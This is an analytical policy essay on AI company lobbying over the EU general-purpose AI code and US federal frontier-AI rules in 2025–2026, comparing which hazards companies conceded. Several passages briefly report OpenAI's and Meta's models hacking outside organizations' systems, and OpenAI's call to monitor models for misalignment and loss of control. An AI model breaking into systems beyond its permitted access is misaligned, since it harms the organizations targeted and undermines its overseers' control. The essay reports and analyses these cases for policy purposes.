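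The argument from the Act's definition is stronger, because the definition does require the risk to be specific to advanced capabilities. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, gave two answers in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that a recital in the Act refers to international approaches that include harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. It also argued that advanced models amplify existing risks through their unprecedented scale as well as their new capabilities. The first answer has limited legal force, since a recital cannot override a law's articles. The second fits the Act's reference to reach, but reach is part of the test for impact, and specificity to advanced capabilities is a separate requirement.

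The group had already considered the first draft too narrow. CDT (2024) wrote that the "large-scale" condition could lead developers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, who most need protection. It also opposed the word "illegal" because courts had not yet settled how discrimination law applies to these models.

Supporters of the third draft said it made compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society organizations replied that only one of the frameworks cited in support of the draft set out to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. They added that Meta's and Google's frameworks omitted bias and discrimination. If the code requires only what companies already test for, it will leave out any danger they have chosen to ignore.

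The final text partly reversed the change. Developers must now draw up a list of possible systemic risks, using examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, the environment and concentration of power. They then decide which risks on the list meet the Act's definition. A developer must therefore consider discrimination, but it can conclude, as the joint paper did, that bias is not specific to advanced capabilities, and assess it no further.

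### Whether companies had privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory presents the removal of discrimination from the list of systemic risks as a lobbying success. It reports that Google and Microsoft asked for the change in identical words and concludes that they coordinated.

The papers support part of this account, since the companies did ask for the change and the next draft made it. But the identical wording probably came from a shared text such as the joint paper, and filing a joint position is a normal way to lobby. According to the joint paper, the chairs, the experts leading the working groups, had also asked in their feedback form whether to remove discrimination. The drafters were therefore considering the change before the companies endorsed it, although earlier lobbying could have prompted the question.

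The Observatory's evidence on access is stronger. The AI Office invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly made up nearly half of those invited, and France's Mistral also took part. About 350 other organizations had no access to these workshops and, according to the Observatory's sources, never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, they submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society organizations did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

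Developers arguably should be treated differently, since they have to implement the code and they know what their tests can measure. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but the developers had more direct contact with the people writing the text.

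The Observatory also found that the three consultancies helping the AI Office run the process had ties to model developers. Wavestone, for example, won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. A public administration scholar consulted by the Observatory said such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. The European Commission and the AI Office did not reply to the Observatory before publication. The Commission says in its own account of the process that the AI Office guaranteed all participants access to the information and the ability to contribute meaningfully, which is hard to reconcile with the missing minutes.

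### The dispute over outside assessors

The second draft would have let outside evaluators examine some ("grey-box") or all ("white-box") of a model's inner workings. The joint paper called this a "red line." It called for limiting evaluators to an application programming interface and letting companies decide whether to publish the results.

Security is a legitimate concern, but an evaluator who can only send requests may miss dangerous abilities, as Anthropic had told NTIA.

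The joint paper would have made outside assessment optional in every case. It would have encouraged a company to seek one only if the company lacked the expertise to assess its model itself and also could not show that the model added no substantial risk beyond models already on the EU market. The second condition is the marginal-risk argument from the open-weight debate, with competitors' models as the baseline. Because of the first condition, a company with a capable safety team would never have been encouraged to seek outside assessment, however dangerous its model.

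Google also raised the issue with German politicians. In *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, sent to the finance ministry in February 2025, it said compulsory third-party assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. In *AI Act Code of Practice*, a one-page brief for members of parliament, it said the draft required outside assessment at every step of AI development. The joint paper, which Google filed with another ministry eight days later, argued in more detail about when an assessment should be required.

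Microsoft's position changed more. Its 2023 US licensing proposal included outside testing before release. In February 2025, in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access and suggested alternatives such as bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. In April it asked the drafters to make external assessment voluntary, because qualified assessors were scarce and the Act allows internal testing. Both points are accurate, but assessors were at least as scarce in 2023, so the shortage does not explain the change in Microsoft's position.

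The companies failed to block a requirement for independent external evaluation but won important exceptions. The final code waives the requirement if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know it in detail, which in practice usually means it is one of the developer's own models. This prevents companies from avoiding external evaluation by comparing their model with a competitor's closed one.

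The second exception could still bring back the moving-baseline problem from the open-weight debate. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it judges that a new model adds no material risk. Once the developer has done its own assessment of that model, it can use the model as the reference for the next release. Each internal assessment must still consider the total risk, which provides some protection.

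| Request | Final code |
|---|---|
| Remove discrimination from the compulsory list | Accepted, but companies must consider it |
| Make manipulation optional | Rejected |
| Make external assessment voluntary | Rejected, with two exceptions |
| Review safety frameworks yearly instead of every six months | Accepted, unless there is reason to review them sooner |
| Assess the model without considering how products use it | Mostly rejected; assessments include foreseeable uses in other software |
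| Drop duties concerning "near misses" | Partly accepted; companies must still consider them when identifying risks |

Trade associations mostly complained about the burden of compliance and said less about particular hazards. Twelve digital associations called the third draft "encouraging" but insufficient, and its reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Associations responded more favorably to the final text. Bitkom (2025) said the experts had simplified the code and brought it closer to the Act, but wanted them to fix its extensive and vaguely worded testing duties. BSA welcomed its greater flexibility and closer match with the Act's scope, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

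### Who signed

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon and IBM. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

Anthropic agreed to sign the code, saying it advanced transparency, safety and accountability, values the company had long supported. OpenAI also agreed to sign, but said Europe had focused on regulation for too long and should now help companies build. Google signed with reservations about copyright, exposure of trade secrets and delays in approving products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025).

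xAI said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its choice is unusually informative because it separates the hazards from the rest of the code. A company that disliked much of the EU's approach was still willing to commit to assessing weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation.

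Meta's refusal to sign is weaker evidence of its view of the hazards. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as writing that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI." He said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and that this overreach would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe. PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission's AI Code of Practice, Citing 'Overreach'* reports that he also cited an open letter in which the leaders of 46 European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Mistral's chief executive had signed that letter, but Mistral still signed the code. Google also signed, though it had made many of the same complaints as Meta about the drafts.

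Meta kept trying to change the code after refusing to sign it. In September 2025 it sent the German economics ministry a paper calling for revisions to the code and the Commission's guidelines, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026).

### Enforcement and the digital omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

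Signing matters more now that fines are possible. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta avoided committing to the code's methods, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own are good enough.

Companies have also been lobbying on the "digital omnibus," a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Meta registered its lobbying on the package as simplifying the AI Act and EU privacy law, in Lobbyregister's *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed in January 2026 that the omnibus resulted largely from big technology companies' lobbying, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying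 the EU*. The Centre invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and several trade associations to respond. The claim goes further than the one about the code, because many European manufacturers and banks also wanted a delay, as the open letter from 46 business leaders shows.

The omnibus leaves the four compulsory dangers in place, but it creates a gap in the rules on discrimination. The argument for taking discrimination off the code's list was that bias depends on how a company uses a model, and that the Act's rules for high-risk uses would cover it. The omnibus postpones those rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Until then, a developer can decide that bias is not a systemic risk, and a company that builds a hiring tool on its model has no duty under the Act's high-risk rules to test the tool for bias. Rejected applicants can still sue under discrimination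 law if they find out that the tool ranked them unfairly.

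## Federal policy in 2025 and 2026: from the AI Action Plan comments to company proposals for a regulator

In early 2025, American developers lobbied over the EU code and also wrote to the new administration in Washington. President Trump had told his staff to produce an AI Action Plan within 180 days. On February 6 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public which "priority actions" the plan should include, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Comments closed on March 15.

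About eighteen months later, several of the same companies had published plans for federal regulation of their most advanced models. Trump was president both times, so a change of government cannot explain why the companies' statements changed, though it might explain the shift between 2023 and 2025.

### What the Harvard study measured

The White House published 10,068 responses to its request for comments on the AI Action Plan in April 2025. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), closely examines 45 of them. These came from 16 large technology companies, five smaller ones, four venture capital organizations, six industry associations and 14 others, including universities, advocacy groups and companies outside technology.

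The researchers used a language model to sort the full set of comments into six worldviews. Accelerationists want speed and little regulation, while open AI innovators want developers to share models and data. Responsible AI advocates emphasize fairness and transparency, and the public interest group emphasizes rights and inclusion. Safety advocates focus on catastrophic risks, and national security hawks focus on competition with other countries. Most comments received a primary and a secondary label. To check the method, the researchers gave comments to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models agreed about 99 percent of the time on what kind of organization had written a comment and about 85 percent on its worldview. The researchers then used only Gemini, which was cheaper. After they discarded 485 comments as vague, unserious or off-topic, 9,583 remained.

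Their main finding about safety is that industry advocacy for it was "largely absent", with Anthropic a notable exception. They also count Intel as a safety advocate, mostly because it recommended hardware security features. Industry respondents rarely mentioned discrimination, a risk companies had readily conceded to the EU a few years earlier.

The 85 percent figure measures how often the two models gave the same label, which could still be wrong. Carvão and colleagues also revised their instructions after that test, so the figure applies to an earlier version of them. If the models differed as often under the final instructions, the second model would have labeled about 1,400 comments differently. The researchers corrected a few errors by hand but do not report how often the labels matched a human reader's judgment.

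The labels also record what a comment emphasizes rather than what it concedes. The model was instructed to classify a comment as a national security hawk if it stressed American leadership in international competition. A company that warned about biological weapons in one paragraph and about China in ten would probably get that label, and the totals would omit its warning about biological weapons. The model also counted every trade association as civil society, including those that represent technology companies.

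The study is therefore good evidence that few companies made catastrophic risk a priority in March 2025, but it can't show that the others denied the risk. It is also weaker evidence of public opinion than its description of the responses as a "representative snapshot" suggests, because the commenters chose to take part.

### Danger from China

The only danger described at length in OpenAI's 15-page filing, signed by its global affairs chief Lehane (2025), is that China will overtake the United States. OpenAI warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to manipulate its models to cause harm. It also said DeepSeek's models were more likely to explain how to commit identity fraud and steal intellectual property.

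OpenAI's filing mentioned weapons once, in a list of tasks for the government. OpenAI wanted officials to give companies tools and classified intelligence to reduce national security risks that frontier models "exacerbated," with cyber and CBRN as examples, so it conceded that the models add to the danger. OpenAI had supported licensing in 2023, but it now wanted companies to work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis," which is step 3 on the four-step scale. The filing did not mention loss of control.

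OpenAI also cited competition with China in its comments on copyright, writing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on anything and American ones lost fair use. It criticized the British government's plan to let rights holders opt out of AI training, saying it would create the same barriers as EU law, although OpenAI had supported a similar approach in its evidence to the House of Lords.

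Anthropic also wrote about foreign adversaries and asked for stricter export controls on computing power and some model weights. It warned that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime." But it also treated its own models as a possible source of danger. It said the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI systems posed them. It also wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute. This position is step 4, conditional on evidence.

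The other companies, as quoted by Carvão and colleagues, said less about what their own models might do:

- **Google** said risk depended on use, and contrasted autocorrect with AI in an emergency room.
- **Microsoft** named threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia while urging US defense and intelligence agencies to adopt American AI. None of the quoted passages mentions the licenses it had proposed in 2023.
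- **Meta** argued that export controls on open-weight models would weaken the United States and help China.
- **Andreessen Horowitz** opposed rules based on "speculative fear" and wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI.

Andreessen Horowitz belongs at step 2, because it disputed the evidence for acting before harm occurs. The security company CrowdStrike disagreed, at least about cyberattacks, and told OSTP that AI had already given unsophisticated attackers the abilities of a nation-state. Both investors in AI startups and CrowdStrike had commercial reasons for their positions, since investors could gain from playing down such attacks and CrowdStrike sells protection against them.

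The China argument is partly about safety, because a hostile government with much better AI than the United States could use it for espionage or war, and an American law would not bind that government. But the argument has little bearing on whether an American model could help a terrorist or escape its developer's control. Those dangers would remain even if the United States won the AI race, and they might arrive sooner if companies hurried to win it.

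### Preemption in exchange for voluntary testing

OpenAI proposed that companies in a voluntary federal program share information about risks and capabilities in return for liability protection, including preemption of state laws on frontier model security. Its example of such a law was SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

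Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws affecting frontier models, and Meta warned of an "unworkable regulatory environment." Investors agreed, with True Ventures fearing a "50-state AI regulatory morass" and Andreessen Horowitz saying that a national market needs federal rules.

The companies had a reasonable complaint about conflicting laws. Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in state legislatures by early March. A developer usually offers the same model everywhere, so fifty definitions of a dangerous capability would add paperwork without a proportionate gain in safety. A small company would find that harder to manage than Google would.

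But preemption usually replaces state duties with federal ones, and OpenAI proposed a voluntary program. If a state required developers to report stolen model weights, a company that joined the federal program could have escaped that duty without accepting another in its place. The public would have benefited only if the program produced more safety than the state laws it displaced, and OpenAI proposed no minimum requirements for participating companies.

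OSTP made a second request in the autumn of 2025, this time about regulations that hinder AI. OpenAI's reply of October 27, also signed by Lehane (2025), is mostly about electricity. The company said that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States had added 51, and asked for a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year.

In the reply, OpenAI also made an unusual argument for deregulation on safety grounds. Export rules can treat sharing sensitive technical information with a foreign colleague as an export, even inside the United States. OpenAI said companies might therefore need a license before vetted staff could test a model for CBRN risks. It also wanted legal immunity for approved tests of whether a model would produce child sexual abuse material, since testers could otherwise be prosecuted. These requests are narrow and sensible, and they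 show that OpenAI considered both hazards serious enough to test for.

In October, OpenAI made its preemption request more specific, proposing that a company qualify for preemption by partnering with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. OpenAI said states could still experiment with policies on child safety, education and jobs. Newsom had signed SB 53 four weeks earlier, and preemption on these terms could have let OpenAI avoid that law's duties. OpenAI also said federal regulation should not "outpace consensus-based standards," so it was asking for relief from state rules before it would accept national ones.

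The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also replied, in a letter praising OSTP and strongly supporting the Action Plan, which the White House had published in July (Richards, 2025).

The companies got part of what they wanted in December 2025, when Trump issued Executive Order 14365 to halt state-by-state regulation of AI and prepare for federal preemption. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) described this strategy as still not fully carried out in May 2026. By then, New York and Illinois had joined California in pursuing frontier safety laws.

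### Policy papers instead of comments

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government early access to models and explicitly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Trump had canceled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version. He said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

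OpenAI published its proposals the next day, and Anthropic and Google followed later in June. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out his company's position in August. These documents are policy papers, not public comments. No agency had asked for them, and officials did not have to respond.

The companies' policy papers still bear on what they concede, because they address the same government about the same models. The companies also chose the subjects, so the hazards they included or left out are better evidence of their concerns than answers to an agency's questions. But supporting a future law commits a company to little, which weakens the papers as evidence. In its own proposal, a company can be vague about the penalties and deadlines it would have to address when commenting on a draft.

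### Anthropic's power to block

Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one Anthropic suggested to NTIA in 2023, but the financial tests would exclude small companies.

The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three dangers. Anthropic's NTIA comment had not listed automated research as a hazard. The 2026 framework deals only with catastrophes and leaves out bias and manipulation, which the comment had listed.

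Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, examine the models and publish a review. This requirement would take effect within six months after the law is enacted, although Anthropic admits that the field of evaluators is not yet mature. In 2023, Anthropic wanted the law to require outside testing only once good testing was available, and it proposed no deadline.

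Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of dangerous models. It suggests several ways to do this, such as letting an agency bar a developer from releasing more models until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, thought Trump's order should go further and require testing for all four risks.

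Under one limit that Anthropic suggests for this power, the agency could act if the developer had skipped a required step, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either of them had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own assessment of the risk. If intelligence officers learned that a terrorist group had found a way around a model's safeguards, and the evaluator had missed it, the agency might have no grounds to intervene until the developer or evaluator revised its assessment.

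There is good reason to limit an agency's discretion, since officials who can block models could use that power against a company they dislike. The concern was practical, because within days of the proposal the government had intervened over Anthropic's own models. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States was now able and willing to stop a model from spreading, but had no clear answer about who should decide or on what evidence.

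Anthropic's position on developers' legal duties changed more than its view of the danger. In 2024 it asked California to limit enforcement of SB 1047 before harm occurred and to leave contractors out of the bill's whistleblower protections. Its 2026 framework would allow enforcement before harm, protect contractors, and require developers to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt. SB 53 does not require developers to report thefts that hurt nobody.

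Anthropic's position on preemption was nearly the opposite of OpenAI's in 2025. It said Congress should override state laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and only for the specific functions that law covers. Under its proposal, complying with the federal law would not make a company immune to state claims.

### OpenAI's move to mandatory rules

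In its June agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the most advanced models could create cyber and CBRN risks and called frontier safety a matter of national security and public safety. It wanted Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. CAISI would also monitor progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build increasingly capable successors.

OpenAI published a longer blueprint on the same day. Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* lists seven duties in the blueprint, including independent audits, security for model weights, and liability with no blanket safe harbors. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had asked for liability protection in return for voluntary cooperation.

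OpenAI went further in September, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments." He asked for laws requiring developers to monitor their models for misalignment, which he defined as pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries. If a model broke into another organization's systems during development or testing, the developer would have to notify that organization promptly. He also called for shared standards on when AI development should slow down or stop.

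This moves OpenAI from step 3 to step 4 on cyber and CBRN risks, and from silence to step 4 on loss of control. It had a recent reason to raise the subject, because its own models had hacked outside systems, and it could hardly have told Congress that the hazard was hypothetical. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times revealed at the end of September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

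Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the California bills it was now supporting, and said the company had changed its position because of a jump in capabilities. He was less precise when he listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported." OpenAI was not listed as a registered supporter shortly before the bill became law, and a month after Newsom signed it, the company was seeking preemption of state laws on frontier safety.

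OpenAI still wants preemption, but now only after Congress has created a comprehensive federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress could override state laws immediately, while CAISI might need years to develop tests and qualify assessors, leaving neither system working in the meantime. The institute also objects that the blueprint does not define "severe risk," although several duties depend on the term, and that CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it is supposed to measure. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests are ready.

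OpenAI's proposal differs most from Anthropic's in not letting the evaluator block a release. OpenAI promised to slow or stop work it could not make safe, and wanted common rules for doing so, but it did not propose giving an agency the power to enforce a halt.

### Google's self-certification body

In 2023 Google preferred existing regulators to a "Department of AI." Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a new body, the frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Industry would fund it, and its board would include independent directors and company representatives. A federal agency would supervise it and could veto its rules. The closest model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for American stockbrokers.

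Google argues that such a body could hire experts at market salaries and revise standards faster than a government agency. Both claims are plausible. The danger is that companies would fund and help run their own regulator, so much would depend on how closely the federal agency supervised them.

Before releasing a substantially new frontier model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate standards. Auditors would check once a year whether the developer had followed its procedures. They would report to FARO in confidence, after the developer had a chance to correct any problems. Audits of the models themselves would begin once FARO had adopted technical standards.

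A procedural audit can show that a company skipped a promised test, but not whether the test was any good. If a company's framework requires ten questions about pathogens and an attacker would ask a hundred, the company could pass the audit with a dangerous model.

Google is also unclear about how much of this would be compulsory. In the paper, FARO would ensure that companies take part in annual audits, but elsewhere Google says only that they "could" hire auditors while standards are being developed. Google's summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), refers to "voluntary audits." Google probably belongs at step 4 on cyber and CBRN risks, because FARO could enforce its rules, but the duties it proposes are less definite than Anthropic's.

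Google clearly concedes those two hazards, which it had not done in its 2023 paper to EU negotiators. But the new paper does not name loss of control as a frontier risk, although Google had signed an EU code that requires companies to assess that risk. Google also writes that "the greatest risk of all" would be missing out on AI's benefits. Meta similarly told NTIA in 2024 that the most severe risk was American regulation.

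For ordinary uses of AI, Google mostly wants to apply or amend existing law. It accepts some new duties, including watermarks on generated media and rules to stop chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence in children. It does not list discrimination among its priorities. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that by dividing AI into two tiers, Google is helping to decide which harms deserve special attention. This is a fair criticism, though existing civil rights law does apply to employers that use AI. Discrimination is harder to prove under that law without access to the software.

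### Meta's rejection of review before release

In his August essay, Zuckerberg saw a different main danger in a single entity having too much control over AI, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta was releasing the weights of one new model at the time and planned to release another's within weeks, so this view supported its product strategy. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) notes that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

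Meta rejected government review before release. Zuckerberg warned that delaying American models "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead, as quoted in *Zuckerberg's Superintelligence Memo*. He offered to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Meta's independent board would approve the company's safety criteria and review whether releases met them.

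Early access could be useful because it would give officials more time to prepare for a new capability than seeing only the finished model. But they would have no power to delay the release, and further training can add abilities that an early version lacked. A check beforehand is more valuable in Meta's case because it planned to release the model's weights, which nobody can recall once they are released.

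Zuckerberg wanted regulation of biological weapons to target physical production and distribution rather than models or knowledge. Such rules, like the DNA order screening that OpenAI suggested to NTIA in 2024, can work whichever model an attacker uses. In September, OpenAI endorsed a California bill on this screening, but as an addition to duties on developers. Meta would leave the duty with other industries, which puts the company at step 3 for its own models.

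*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares these positions and finds no reference to external audits in Zuckerberg's essay. The paper relies on Microsoft's 2023 blueprint, which supports licensing, so it provides no evidence that Microsoft's view of the hazards changed after 2025.

| Company | Hazards newly conceded by 2026 | Strongest duty accepted | What it still contests |
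|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Independent evaluation, with government power to block releases | Broad agency discretion |
| OpenAI | Loss of control and self-improvement, unmentioned in 2025 | Federal testing and mandatory monitoring | Frontier duties for small developers; state rules once a federal law exists |
| Google | Cyber and CBRN, after disputing in 2023 that anyone had identified a specific risk | Attestation to FARO before release | Public audit reports; a new regime for everyday uses |
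| Meta | Concentrated control of AI, which it ranks first | None on its own models; offers early government access | Review before release; biosecurity rules for models |

In 2025 most companies echoed the administration's language about dominance. By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the president for mandatory rules, even though he said he would never "stifle" the technology. Their concessions are more credible because they were no longer telling the White House what it wanted to hear.

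By then, companies also had a commercial reason to want a federal law. They already faced state laws, and one national standard would be easier to follow than several. Supporting a federal law also placed no new duties on them as long as Congress did nothing. OpenAI urged Congress to act before it adjourned and expected to back bills that materially raised safety standards, but in its September essay it did not endorse a particular federal bill. An endorsement would have been stronger evidence because it would have committed the company to specific duties.

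### The objection from smaller competitors

Rules written by the largest developers may suit those developers best. Pielemeier and colleagues cite Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses, as one of the competitors that objected to these calls for regulation. In its response, Cohere asks who gets to define the rules for AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026) raised a similar concern about the government's own plans. The administration had shared its confidential framework for access to frontier models with only the largest companies. The coalition argued that this disadvantaged smaller and open-source developers and could let the biggest firms capture their regulator. It also said Congress needed to see the framework to write a law.

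Lehane partly answered this in OpenAI's September essay. He wrote that frontier duties should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and that a law should not be a disguised restriction on open-weight models. He added that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading companies currently set their own rules. Anthropic's financial thresholds would also exempt small developers.

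Exempting small companies addresses the complaint about cost but not the one about influence. A startup that is exempt today may cross the threshold in two years, and will then have to follow standards that its larger competitors helped to write. This objection applies most to Google's FARO, since companies become members only after they have developed a frontier model. Publishing draft standards for comment would help, and would let outsiders see what each company had asked for.

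### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to examine the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord also covers protections against unintended access to computer systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

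Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding" and planned to appoint a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The companies were already following some of its terms or had promised to. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

The accord is a step 3 commitment for every company that signed it. Meta conceded the most, because it accepted an outside auditor seven weeks after an essay that did not mention one. Anthropic and OpenAI signed something much weaker than the laws they had asked for. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start," while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported. The text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over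 time.

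## Hazards and narrowing conditions compared across the cases

Companies accepted binding duties on weapons and cyberattacks more readily than on copyright, where the harm already had a price. The table rates their main submissions and policy papers on the four-step scale: 1 (hazard absent), 2 (disputed), 3 (conceded, with voluntary measures only) and 4 (binding duty accepted). "3–4" means a company accepted government action without naming a duty. A dash means there is too little evidence to place any company, often because the government asked about something else.

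| Hazard | EU AI Act, 2020–23 | US audits, 2023 | UK, 2023–26 | Open weights, 2024 | California, 2024–25 | EU code, 2024–26 | US federal, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | OpenAI 1; Google 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft 4; Google 1 | Microsoft, Meta 4; OpenAI 3–4; Google 3 | Microsoft 4; OpenAI, Meta 3 | Anthropic 4; OpenAI 3–4; NetChoice 2 | Signatories 4 | Anthropic, Google 4; OpenAI 3, then 4; Meta 3 |
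| Cyberattack | OpenAI 1; Google 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft 4; Google 1 | Microsoft, Meta 4; OpenAI 3–4; Google 3 | OpenAI 3; Meta 2 (phishing) | Anthropic 4; NetChoice 2 | Signatories 4 | Anthropic, Google 4; OpenAI 3, then 4; Meta 3 |
| Loss of control | OpenAI 1; Google 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft 4; Google 1 | OpenAI 3–4; Meta 2 | – | Anthropic 4; NetChoice 2 | Signatories 4 | Anthropic 4; OpenAI 1, then 4; Google 1 |
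| Discrimination | IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI 4 | BSA, IBM 4 | Google 3 | – | OpenAI 3–4 | Google, Microsoft 3 | Most 1 |
| Privacy | Google 3 | Most 3 or 4 | – | – | – | – | Intel 3 |
| Deception and fakes | IBM, OpenAI 4 | Anthropic 4 | Google, Meta, Microsoft 3 | Hugging Face 3–4 | OpenAI 3–4 | Microsoft 3, then 4 on signing | Google 4 |
| Copyright | – | – | OpenAI, Google, Meta 3; Microsoft 2 | – | – | Full signatories 4; xAI 2 | OpenAI 2 |
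| Job loss | – | – | – | – | – | – | PepsiCo 3 |
| Concentration of power | – | – | Stability AI 3–4; Google 2; OpenAI 1 | – | – | – | Meta 3 |

Some placements are rougher than others. OpenAI and Microsoft described dangers to the public in 2023 without separating weapons from cyberattacks, so each company gets the same step in both rows. Signatories of the EU code get a 4 because they agreed to assess the listed dangers, but the AI Act would have bound them even if they had not signed.

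### Why companies concede some hazards more readily

As at the UK hearings, companies conceded hazards more readily when the burden of doing so would come later. Most duties developers accepted on catastrophic hazards resembled work they were already doing or had promised to do.

Companies' positions on discrimination moved in the opposite direction. They accepted binding duties while they expected the bank or employer using the software to do most of the work, but resisted once the EU code would have required developers to do the testing. By March 2025, few mentioned discrimination to the White House, which had shown little interest in it.

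What companies said about catastrophic hazards also varied with the audience. In Europe, Google agreed to assess loss of control, but it did not raise the risk in Washington. OpenAI moved down the scale and then back up in its American filings and papers. A single filing is therefore a poor guide to a company's settled view.

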